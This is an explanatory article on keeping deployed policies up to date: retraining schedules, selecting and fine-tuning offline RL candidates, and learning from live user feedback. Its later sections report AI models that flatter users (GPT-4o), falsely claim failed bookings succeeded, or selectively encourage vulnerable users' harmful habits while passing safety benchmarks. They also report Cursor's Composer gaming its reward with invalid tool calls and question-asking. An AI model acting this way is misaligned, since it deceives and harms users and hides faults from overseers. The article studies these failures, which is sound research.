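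Behdin and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing upright and hold there. One learner updated its policy throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. The researchers saved a copy of the policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further updates. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the learner. When the joint gradually rusted, the copies got worse because they had not learned to apply enough torque, while the learner stayed near the optimum. The same pattern appeared over 30 runs. However, the result depends on how fast the joint rusts relative to the interval between copies, and the experiment used only one interval.

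The argument from limited capacity implies that a learner could do better by using new feedback, but not that any particular algorithm will. Behdin and colleagues treat problems such as forgetting old skills as faults of the algorithm, separate from the question of whether the task calls for continual learning. This distinction is fair in theory, but a factory has to install a particular algorithm. If updates can cut the arm's success rate from 70 to 40 per cent, the factory may prefer to tolerate some drift.

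Changing conditions are a reason to choose again as well as to refine. Suppose wear reduces the best candidate's success rate from 70 to 50 per cent over a year, while a candidate with a firmer grip stays at 60. Switching halfway through the year recovers part of the loss with a policy the engineers have already tested. But this works only if the pool happens to contain a policy that suits the new conditions.

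### Periodic retraining with review

A factory can also retrain the arm at intervals, test the new version and have someone approve it. Suppose the arm loses 1 point per week through wear. If nobody updates it for a year, it loses an average of 26 points over the year. If the engineers retrain it every four weeks and spend one week on review, each new version is one week out of date when they install it and five weeks out of date when they replace it, so the average loss is 3 points. Retraining recovers 23 of the 26 points, and a learner that adapted instantly and never made a bad update could add only the remaining 3. If the arm lost 10 points per week, the same schedule would leave an average loss of 30 points, and faster updates would be much more valuable.

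Behdin and colleagues discuss this objection and accept that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to learn. They even count it as continual learning if the system itself decides when to retrain. But they argue that people usually make that decision, so the updates depend on what people know. They think this matters most where people know little, as in exploring other planets, or where performance has no upper limit, as in stock trading.

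Their examples don't show how much this autonomy adds. Cursor Tab uses a fixed model between releases, so it is closer to very frequent retraining than to a system that changes with every interaction. Its higher acceptance rate could come from training on users' responses at all, from doing so every two hours, or from both. To separate these effects, Cursor would have to compare the same training method at several release intervals.

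On safety, Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy either degrades or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. This is a good argument against never updating a deployed system, but a weaker one against reviewed retraining, which updates the system and gives engineers a fixed version to test each time. Behdin and colleagues also advise practitioners to ask whether periodic retraining is "costly, slow, or insufficient" before investing in continual learning. For an arm that loses a point a week, periodic retraining is probably adequate unless each round is expensive.

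## Choosing and refining under one budget

The engineers can refine one candidate for a while, measure the result, and switch to another if its scores are disappointing, so they don't have to choose between selection and refinement before the first trial. Bozkurt and colleagues published a method for doing this in May 2026 and a revised version in July. To their knowledge, nobody had treated selection and fine-tuning as a single problem before.

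### The joint problem

Suppose there are K candidates and a budget of N iterations. In each iteration, the program picks a lineage, fine-tunes its latest policy and measures the new one. If v with indices i and j is the value of the policy in lineage i after j iterations, the best value available in hindsight is

$$v_{\max}=\max_{1\le i\le K,\ 0\le j\le N} v^{i}_{j}$$

At the end, the program returns the policy with the highest measured value. Its regret is the gap between v_max and that value.

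This benchmark is demanding because it gives every lineage N iterations, while the program has only N to divide among all of them. With 16 candidates, the benchmark uses 16 times the program's budget.

The number of iterations depends on how much interaction goes into measurement. The May study used half of each iteration's 20,000 steps for measurement, so 160,000 steps allowed only eight iterations. The July study used 4,000 steps per iteration for fine-tuning and 1,000 for measurement, so a million steps allowed 200 iterations. With the July split, the May study's 160,000 steps would have allowed 32 iterations and 128,000 training steps instead of 80,000.

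Shorter measurements are also noisier. On the walking robots, 10,000 steps cover at least ten runs, while 1,000 steps may cover only one. Each trial on the factory arm either succeeds or fails, so one trial per measurement would be nearly useless. So few runs were enough in the July study because it fixed the robot's starting state within each experiment, which removes much of the variation between runs. A factory could do the same only if every part arrived in the same position.

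### Forecasting from a lineage's recent scores

The May method first ranks the candidates by FQE, but it doesn't trust the estimates themselves. Every candidate starts with the same provisional score, the average return in the log, and the ranking only determines which candidate to try first. The program fine-tunes and measures that candidate, adds the score to the lineage's history, and fits a model to the history:

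$$v_t=\beta_0+\beta_1 v_{t-1}+\beta_2 v_{t-2}+\epsilon_t,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\epsilon_t)=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\epsilon_{t-1}^2$$

Here v_t is the lineage's score at iteration t and ε_t is a normally distributed error. The equation for the score is an autoregressive model, AR(2), which predicts each score from the previous two and can therefore follow a trend. The equation for the variance is an ARCH(1) model, in which a large error is more likely after another large error.

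Suppose the last two scores were 50 and 56, and the fitted model adds half of the latest change to the latest score (β₀ = 0, β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = −0.5). It predicts that the next score will be 59. If that score is actually 55, the error is −4 and the following prediction is 54.5. With α₀ = 4 and α₁ = 0.5, the variance for that prediction is 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12, so the 95th percentile is about 60.2. If the score is 59 as predicted, the variance is 4, and the following prediction is 60.5 with a 95th percentile of about 63.8.

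For later iterations, the program simulates 100 continuations of each lineage up to the end of the budget. It takes the 95th percentile across these simulations at each future iteration and uses the highest of these percentiles as the lineage's upper confidence bound. The lineage with the highest bound gets the next iteration.

The bound for a candidate that has not been fine-tuned is the log's average return. The program therefore continues with a refined lineage as long as the lineage's bound is at least that average, and otherwise tries the next candidate in the FQE ranking. This threshold rises with the quality of the log, so a lineage needs a high bound to continue if the log comes from a skilled policy, whereas almost any sign of progress is enough if the log comes from random behaviour.

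The model has five parameters, which is a lot for so few scores. Even a lineage that got all eight iterations would have only eight real scores, plus five copies of the log's average that the method adds to get started. The 95th percentile of 100 simulations also depends on only about five of them. The forecasts are therefore rough, although the program may only need them to tell rising lineages from falling ones.

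### The smallest margin

The July method drops FQE and gives every lineage one iteration before it starts choosing among them. It then fits a straight line to each lineage's last few scores and extends the line a few iterations ahead, or to the end of the budget if that comes sooner. The uncertainty s̃ of the forecast ṽ grows with the scatter of the scores around the line and with how far ahead the forecast is.

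An upper confidence bound would normally be ṽ + cs̃, with someone choosing c in advance. The July method instead raises c from a low value until one lineage's bound reaches b, the best score so far in any lineage. The same lineage comes out of the rule

$$i=\arg\min_i\ \frac{b-\tilde v_i}{\tilde s_i}$$

The fraction is the margin that a lineage needs, in units of its own uncertainty, to match the best score. Suppose b is 66 and the program looks four iterations ahead:

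| Lineage | Last four scores | Forecast | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 44, 46, 50 | 62.6 ± 1.7 | 2.0 |
| B | 62, 50, 66, 54 | 53.6 ± 23.9 | 0.5 |

The program chooses B because B's scores vary enough that it could exceed 66 again, even though they are falling slightly and A's are rising steadily. If all of A's scores were six points higher, its forecast would be 68.6 and its margin −1.5, and the program would choose A. The rule favours uncertain lineages when no forecast reaches the best score, and reliable ones when some forecasts exceed it. If forecast errors are normally distributed, the rule picks the lineage most likely to beat the best score, regardless of how large the improvement might be.

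A lineage that stays at almost exactly 10 gets a forecast of 10 with very little uncertainty, so its margin is very large. It might be about to improve, but the rule cannot detect this.

### A three-iteration example

Bozkurt and colleagues use a small example to show why the best choice depends on the remaining budget. Engineers have two options and three iterations. Option 1 produces a policy worth 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Option 2 produces a policy worth 3 with probability 0.1, a policy worth 2 with probability 0.1, and otherwise 0. The engineers know these probabilities, the iterations are independent, and only the best policy counts.

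Once the engineers have a policy worth 1, only option 2 can improve on it, so they use it for the rest of the budget. The open question is what to do while the best value is still 0. Working backwards from the end gives the expected final value with two iterations left:

| Best value so far | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

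For p = 0.6, the two possible first moves are worth

$$\text{option 1: } 0.6(1.55)+0.4(1.02)=1.338$$

$$\text{option 2: } 0.1(3)+0.1(2.19)+0.8(1.02)=1.335$$

and for p = 0.9 they are worth

$$\text{option 1: } 0.9(1.55)+0.1(1.26)=1.521$$

$$\text{option 2: } 0.1(3)+0.1(2.19)+0.8(1.26)=1.527$$

The best first move is therefore option 1 at p = 0.6 but option 2 at p = 0.9, even though the higher p makes option 1 more attractive. Option 1 is useful only for securing a value of 1. At p = 0.9, one attempt nearly always succeeds, so the engineers can gamble on option 2 first. If the gamble succeeds, they never need option 1 and have more iterations for option 2. At p = 0.6, an attempt at option 1 often fails, and starting early leaves time for another.

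The differences are only 0.003 and 0.006, so a wrong first move would hardly matter here. The pattern is also less simple than the two cases suggest, because by the same calculation option 1 is the better first move only when p is between about 0.57 and 0.81.

This example inspired the smallest-margin rule, but the rule doesn't solve it. Suppose the forecasts equal the true averages and the uncertainties equal the true standard deviations. At p = 0.9, option 1 has an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and option 2 has 0.5 and about 1.02. The margins are −3.0 and −0.5, so the rule starts with option 1. Once it has a policy worth 1, the margins are 0.33 and 0.49, and it picks option 1 again, which can't help. The rule doesn't account for the fact that option 1's values can't exceed 1, or for how many iterations remain except when the budget is about to run out. Real lineages have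 trends, which the example leaves out, so this is not strong evidence that the rule works badly in practice, but experiments are needed to show that it works well.

### Results with small budgets

The May experiments used four simulated legged robots (Hopper, Cheetah, Walker and Ant) with four logs each. For each of the 16 logs, Bozkurt and colleagues trained 16 candidates with AWAC, IQL, Cal-QL and a further algorithm, ReBRAC. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the value of a random policy and 100 is v_max. The averages were:

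| Method | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| FQE's choice, not refined | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Best candidate in hindsight, not refined | 79.0 | 75.3 |
| Winner of online evaluation, not refined | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| FQE's choice, refined | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Adaptive method | 85.0 | 82.6 |

Online evaluation divided the whole budget equally among the 16 candidates. With a budget of 160,000 steps, each candidate got 10,000, and the chosen policy was on average within half a point of the best. These candidates differed so much that ten runs each were nearly always enough.

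Some scores fall as the budget grows because each score is a share of v_max, which rises when lineages have more iterations. The unrefined candidates score lower at the larger budget even though the policies are the same. The adaptive method's lead over the best unrefined candidate grew from 6.0 to 7.3 points.

The contrast between two logs at 160,000 steps explains much of the average:

| Method | Hopper, random log | Walker, medium-expert log |
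|---|---|---|
| FQE's choice, not refined | 0.6 | 22.7 |
| Winner of online evaluation, not refined | 3.8 | 100.0 |
| FQE's choice, refined | 57.6 | 6.1 |
| Adaptive method | 62.1 | 97.5 |

The Hopper log came from random actions, and none of the 16 candidates was any good, so testing them all wasted the budget. Refining almost any of them would have helped. The Walker log contained skilled behaviour, and one of the candidates was already better than anything fine-tuning produced. FQE picked a different candidate, and fine-tuning made it worse.

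The adaptive method did well in both cases, and its switching point probably helped. The Hopper log contains random actions and has a low average return, so the method could stay with an improving lineage. The Walker log has a high average return, so the method would have switched quickly away from weak lineages until it found a strong one.

Hopper's random log also accounts for more than half of the adaptive method's average lead over online evaluation, which is 6.5 points at 160,000 steps across 16 logs. Without that log, the lead is about 3 points. Online evaluation did better on six of the logs, though never by more than 2.5 points. An engineer who already had one good candidate in the pool would have done about as well with careful testing as with the adaptive method.

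### Results with large budgets

The July study kept the 16-candidate pools and the four algorithms but used 23 logs from nine simulated environments. These included mazes, a double pendulum, a swimming robot, two arm tasks and the same four kinds of legged robot. The averages were:

| Method | 750,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate, not refined | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| Best candidate, not refined | 28.9 | 28.6 |
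| One random candidate, refined | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| All 16 refined equally | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| Active method | 76.6 | 82.3 |

Refining one random candidate and refining all 16 equally have similar averages, but they do well on different tasks. On the mazes, the pendulum and the arm tasks, 12 or 13 iterations per candidate were enough. Equal refinement averaged 97 on these tasks at a million steps, and the active method could add only about a point. On the legged robots, policies improved only after long fine-tuning, and equal refinement averaged 32, compared with 49 for a single random candidate and 71 for the active method.

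The active method lost the most from the smaller budget. On the legged robots its average fell from 71 to 61, and on three of their 12 logs it did worse than refining one candidate picked at random. Exploring the pool uses a larger share of a small budget and leaves less for refining the lineage that proves promising. Picking at random uses none of the budget on exploration, but the engineers have to accept whatever lineage they draw.

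### Why the rankings reversed

In the May study, testing all the candidates beat refining one of them by 42 points at 160,000 steps. In the July study, refining one beat the best unrefined candidate by 36 points at a million steps. The studies differ in several ways that favour refinement in July, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

The budget is the most obvious difference. Splitting eight iterations among 16 candidates gives each half an iteration, while splitting 200 gives each 12.5. As in the earlier break-even example, a lineage may need many iterations just to recover from its initial drop. The May results show the same effect within one study. At 160,000 steps, refinement left FQE's choice worse than before on seven of the 16 logs. At 320,000 steps, it left the choice worse on none of them, and the advantage of online evaluation over refinement had halved to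 20 points.

The July study's candidates also started from a much lower level. On its four legged robots, the best unrefined candidates averaged 7 on the scaled score, compared with 79 on the same kinds of robot in May. Part of this gap comes from the scale, because 200 iterations per lineage produce a much higher v_max than eight do. But the July candidates were also weak in absolute terms, and selection has little to offer when none of the candidates is good. On Hopper, even candidates trained on an expert's log did about as badly as a random policy. Bozkurt and colleagues don't explain this result, which is surprising because imitating an expert should at least give a usable walk. The cause is hard to isolate because the two studies used different simulators and logs, and the July study fixed the starting states.

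The studies also differ in how they chose a checkpoint. The July study refined one candidate and then returned the best policy in its lineage. The corresponding baseline in May appears to have returned the last policy, since its score could fall well below that of the starting policy. If the engineers had kept the starting policy as a fallback and known when to use it, the May average would have been at least 41 instead of 37. Using earlier checkpoints in the lineage might have raised it further.

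The choice of starting candidate can't explain the reversal. The candidate FQE selected in May averaged 31.0 before refinement, while the random candidate in July averaged only 16.3, so this difference should have favoured the May baseline.

### What the comparisons leave out

Neither study includes the obvious alternative of testing all the candidates briefly, refining the winner for the rest of the budget, and keeping its best checkpoint. The May results suggest that this would have worked well. Half of the 320,000-step budget was enough to find a candidate close to the best, with a score of about 75. The engineers could have kept that policy as a fallback and spent the other 160,000 steps refining it, and a gain of less than 8 points would have matched the adaptive method. In the July study, one 1,000-step test per candidate would have taken 1.6 per cent of the largest budget. However,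 the winner's initial score might have been a poor guide to its potential on Hopper, where every candidate started near zero.

The two published procedures also can't return a candidate unchanged, because they measure and store a policy only after fine-tuning it. The best Walker candidate for the medium-expert log scored 100 before any fine-tuning, but the adaptive method could return only refined versions, which averaged 97.5. Measuring each candidate before changing it would fix this but require extra interaction.

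Each experiment used only four random seeds, and the results often varied widely between them. The adaptive method's score of 62.1 on Hopper's random log has a standard deviation of 20.9, which gives a standard error of about 10 points. Its lead of 4.5 points over refining FQE's choice could therefore easily be chance. The average leads in July are less likely to be chance. The active method's overall score had a standard deviation of 1.9 across seeds, and it was 18 points ahead of the next method at a million steps.

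That lead is slightly uncertain because the July study is inconsistent about its window size. The paper says that the main experiments fitted lines to a window of three scores. But its comparison of window sizes lists three as an alternative that scored 5.6 points below the main result, and omits four, so the main experiments probably used four. All the other windows did worse on average. If the researchers chose the window after seeing the results, the reported score is a little optimistic, although the method would still be well ahead with 5.6 points less.

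The scaled scores also make every method look further from success than it is. In the three-iteration example with p = 0.9, running each option three times and keeping the best result would give an expected value of 1.76. The best possible plan for three iterations gives 1.53, so it would score 87 out of 100. The adaptive method's 85.0 may be close to the best any program could do, or well below it, and the scores alone don't show which.

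Bozkurt and colleagues try to put a minimum on this unavoidable regret. They assume that every measured value is an independent draw from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so it makes no difference which lineage the program picks. They derive

$$\text{expected regret}\ \ge\ \sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K(N+1))}{\pi\ln 2}}-\sqrt{2\ln(N+1)}\right)$$

The right-hand side is positive only if K exceeds (N + 1)^q, with q = 2π ln 2 − 1. The paper gives q as about 1.95, but the formula gives 3.36. With eight iterations, the bound is therefore uninformative until the pool has about 1,600 candidates, rather than the 73 implied by the paper's value. With 200 iterations, the pool would need about 53 million. The actual regret under the same assumption is far from zero, at roughly 1.15σ for 16 candidates and eight iterations. This is the difference between the expected maximum of 144 draws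 and that of nine.

The July paper extends the May method, which appeared in the proceedings of a control conference in June 2026, according to Bozkurt and colleagues. The two studies have most of their authors in common, use the same training algorithms, and were run only in simulation. Replication by another group, preferably with the missing baseline and a real robot, would help a factory more than further results from the same setup.

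### Lineages as bandit arms

In a standard pure-exploration bandit, each option, or arm, has a fixed average reward. A lineage has no fixed average, because pulling the arm changes the policy. The goal also differs, since one excellent policy is worth more than a good average.

Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, study how to find the highest single reward. Each arm is a type of machine-learning model, and each pull tries new settings for it. A model type with a lower average can still produce the best result. Their algorithm adds a bonus to each arm's highest reward so far, and the bonus shrinks with the square of the number of pulls.

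They measure regret against the best single arm, which is a lower standard than v_max. In the three-iteration example, always using option 2 gives an expected value of 1.25 and always using option 1 gives less than 1, while the best plan beats both by switching between them. Rezaei Balef and colleagues also rely on the finding that the ranking of good arms stays nearly constant over time. This often doesn't hold in fine-tuning, because a lineage that starts badly may end up the best.

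In *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2023) study arms that improve with use. They assume that an arm's expected reward never falls and that each pull adds no more to it than the previous one. Apart from noise, extending the arm's latest slope to the end of the budget therefore gives an upper limit on the expected reward it can reach. One of their algorithms, R-UCBE, adds a margin for noise to this limit and pulls the arm with the highest total. The July forecast uses much the same extrapolation, but without the assumption that makes it an upper limit.

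Their other algorithm, R-SR, pulls all remaining arms equally often and drops the worst at the end of each phase. With 16 lineages and 200 iterations, it would drop the first lineage after each had received four iterations. The last two would each get 32 in total. That may be too few for a legged robot that needs a long warm-up.

Mussi and colleagues tested R-UCBE and R-SR on five simulated arms, one of which became the best only after 185 pulls. R-UCBE identified this arm consistently once the budget was slightly above 185, while R-SR needed a budget of more than 1,000 to get its error rate below 5 per cent. Yet R-SR had lower regret, because R-UCBE used so many pulls on other arms that the best arm was still underdeveloped when R-UCBE recommended it. An engineer who finds the right lineage in the last iteration has the same problem, because there is no budget left to train it.

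They also prove that any algorithm needs some minimum budget, even if measurements are perfectly accurate. Suppose the gain from each pull shrinks with the square of the number of pulls, and 15 lineages each end the budget 5 points behind the best one on a 100-point scale. In the worst case, no algorithm can be sure of beating a random guess with fewer than about 38 iterations. The May budgets allowed eight and 16. A wrong guess would cause little regret here, since every lineage could come within 5 points of the best, but the problem remains with larger gaps if lineages improve late.

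Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025) describe a worst case of that kind in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*. Most arms stop improving after T/√K pulls while one keeps rising, where T is the budget and K is the number of arms. With 200 iterations and 16 lineages, the good lineage looks like the rest for 50 iterations. Trying each lineage that long would take 800 iterations, four times the budget. In such cases, any algorithm that makes random choices may collect only about 1/√K of the total reward the best arm would have given, or a quarter for 16 lineages, ignoring constants. An algorithm without random choices may collect as little as 1/K.

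The July method's failures look similar. On Swimmer and Ant, lineages often showed no progress for a long time, and the active method could use up its budget by trying one after another. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest that the program should take more risk when no lineage is improving, but warn that such a rule could be brittle. The bandit results show that a complete solution is unlikely, because a better forecast can't help if early scores contain no information about later ones. In that case, the engineers can only commit to a lineage without knowing whether it will improve.

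Often the early scores do contain some information, and Blum and colleagues show how to use it. Their algorithm takes the arms in random order and keeps pulling each until its reward falls below the curve

$$m\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where t is the number of pulls of that arm, τ is close to the full budget and m approximates the best arm's final reward. With α = 1, the curve is a straight line, which suits the worst case. If good arms make most of their progress early, a smaller α puts the curve higher at the start and eliminates poor arms sooner. For α near 0.5, the worst-case loss for 16 arms falls from a factor of about 4 to about 2.5, again ignoring constants. Learning curves from earlier, similar tasks can be used to choose α.

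A factory that fine-tunes a new arm every few months could collect such curves. It would need to change the rule for lineages that drop before they improve, because their scores could fall below the curve within the first few iterations, and the program would then never return to them. Old curves could at least show how long such drops usually last, which the engineers don't know when they decide whether to abandon a lineage.

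## Learning from live user feedback

The argument for refinement depends on the assumption that fine-tuning maximises the reward that matters to the factory. This is easy to arrange for the robot arm, because a sensor can detect whether a part has landed in the bin. Since no sensor can detect whether a chat assistant gave good advice, companies that update such systems after release often use live feedback instead, such as thumbs-up ratings, accepted suggestions or complaints in the next message. This feedback costs them almost nothing and comes from real use. But the users who supply the reward are also part of the environment that the policy acts on, so the policy can earn more reward by serving them better or by influencing how they rate it.

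### Ratings that reward the wrong answer

Users rate an answer by how it strikes them at the time. Suppose a travel assistant tries to book a flight, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. If the assistant reports the error, 20 per cent of users give it a thumbs-up. If it claims that the booking went through, 80 per cent do, and they only learn the truth later, at the airport. Training on these ratings makes the lie more likely. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because extra data averages out only random errors, and these ratings consistently favour the lie.

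On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came about.

OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

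A useful extra signal can change which answer wins, depending on its weight. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.8, while user ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 30 per cent on the ratings, the honest answer wins by 0.88 to 0.83. At 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.85 to 0.80.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how separate groups of users respond to two versions, the small group given the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response and completed the release on 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which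 took about 24 hours.

OpenAI only partly blames user ratings. Its "early assessment" is that each change looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the problem when combined with the others. It says ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI has no evidence that it does so broadly. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account describes a version trained without the ratings, which would show how much the ratings contributed.

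OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each a retrained model that it tested and launched as a whole, so GPT-4o was not learning continuously from its users. The case therefore provides evidence about training on user ratings but little about frequent updating. Because the releases were separate, OpenAI also had an earlier version to go back to.

### Training on simulated users

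A few months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced much worse behaviour in simulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model predicted how satisfied each user would be. The researchers treated the highest-scoring conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and used the new model in the next round.

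The experiments covered four kinds of situation, with 28 variants and about 128,000 opening prompts:

| Situation | Simulated user | Behaviour the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit | Encouraging the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claiming success, or steering the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leaving out the bad consequences |
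| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in the question | Agreeing strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model's answers were almost entirely unproblematic, apart from some of the action advice. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued.

In those runs every simulated user gave ratings that a model could exploit, which is unrealistic for therapy talk. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that experiment with a mix of users, most of whom rewarded sound advice while a minority still rewarded encouragement. A short description of each user's character let the model tell them apart. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

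A majority of users who prefer sound advice doesn't protect the vulnerable minority, because a model that can distinguish the two groups can treat them differently. Suppose vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90 per cent of the time and of sound advice 30 per cent of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10 per cent of the time and of sound advice 80 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, giving everyone sound advice gets an average approval of 79.0 per cent, and giving everyone encouragement gets 11.6 per cent. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving the rest sound advice gets the highest approval, 80.2 per cent.

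Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed conversations from standard safety datasets into the training data, making up as much as 75 per cent of it. In therapy conversations, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task it only changed the form of the deception, from claiming false successes to talking users out of booking, which the filter had more trouble recognising.

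Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the differences from the original model disappeared, as expected if only particular cues trigger the harmful behaviour.

No real person rated any of these answers. Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the action-advice task unrealistic but argue that the rest is plausible for a minority of users. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't specific to one model. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human evaluators' feedback learned to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding answers. That study used real people, but the stakes were lower and the models didn't target individuals.

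### What later tests found

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested these results most directly in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted every situation except booking, made half of the users exploitable, and trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

Eshuijs and colleagues also changed the training algorithm. In the earlier experiments, each round produced 160 conversations, and training used only the best ten and the worst ten. A high-scoring answer that appeared only once could therefore make up a tenth of the positive examples. Eshuijs and colleagues instead used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares five answers to the same prompt and trains on all of them. GRPO does not give rare answers this extra weight, so a model that seldom says harmful things has fewer chances to learn from them.

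A separate judge model scored how harmful each answer was, and the researchers recorded the largest gap between exploitable and other users at any point in training. The table shows rank correlations (on a scale from −1 to 1) with that gap. A negative number in the first row means larger models did less harm.

| | Therapy talk | Action advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
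| Sycophancy benchmark (higher is safer) | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |

Therapy talk differs from the other two tasks in several ways, such as casting the model as a therapist and describing the user's vulnerability outright. In the other tasks, the model must infer vulnerability from how the user writes. Eshuijs and colleagues varied such features separately and traced the reversal to the role and the implicit cues. Larger models are probably better at picking up such cues, which would explain part of the reversal.

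In therapy conversations, the larger models also earned high ratings with answers that contained little harm, so imperfect ratings don't always create a trade-off between reward and safety. Harm from one medium-sized model did not increase during the first half of training but then rose sharply, so the model would have passed a short trial.

Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful. The sycophancy benchmark did for action advice, but not for therapy talk. Together, the two studies show that training on exploitable ratings can produce selective harm under different algorithms and in many models, but not that it always will. The 11 models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards. The correlation is positive in some tasks and negative in others, so it can't be safely extrapolated to today's largest models.

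### Feedback only on what users saw

Users can't rate an answer they never received. The code editor Cursor shows how this affects training. Its Tab feature, described earlier, learns from the suggestions that programmers accept or reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

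$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent.

Training follows the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{s,\ a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The actions a come from the current policy, which is why Cursor has to put each new version in front of users before it can compute the next update. It also means that an action the policy never takes contributes nothing.

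Suppose programmers would accept a certain kind of suggestion 40 per cent of the time, giving an average reward of 0.15 when it is shown, but a run of early rejections has led the model to show it only 1 per cent of the time. If q is the probability of showing the suggestion, the expected push towards showing it more often is proportional to q(1 − q), which is about 25 times weaker at 1 per cent than at 50 per cent. Cursor's huge volume of requests makes up for this in common situations, but not in rare ones. Engineers are also unlikely to notice the mistake, because a suggestion shown too rarely leaves almost no record, whereas one shown too often produces many rejections.

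Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate, which is consistent with a model that has mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. If programmers used the editor as much as before, they accepted only about 1 per cent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). They saw fewer unwanted suggestions, which was the aim, but the figures don't measure how many useful ones the model withheld.

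In March 2026 the company described the same approach for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for programmers. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of tests and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, the updated model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3 per cent faster. These are the company's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error.

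Jackson and colleagues at Cursor also report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way that its designers didn't intend. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and the training program discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The discarded examples were neither rewarded nor penalized, but penalizing failures with valid calls made every other response more likely, including an invalid call. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

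Both hacks exploited missing feedback and made Composer less useful. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking a bigger risk but harder to get away with, because real users object to faults that a benchmark would miss, so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. This is plausible for faults that annoy people, but the argument fails for faults that people like, such as the false booking or the flattery that GPT-4o's test users approved of.

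### A policy that changes its raters

A policy can also raise its score by changing who its users are or what they want. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a change can be desirable, for example when a collision alarm leads to fewer near-collisions.

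Suppose a news feed predicts which articles people will click. It is right 90 per cent of the time for partisan readers and 60 per cent of the time for readers with broad tastes. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 75 per cent. If its choice of articles drives away half of the readers with broad tastes, accuracy rises to 80 per cent, although the feed predicts nobody's clicks any better. The feed could also narrow the tastes of the readers who stay.

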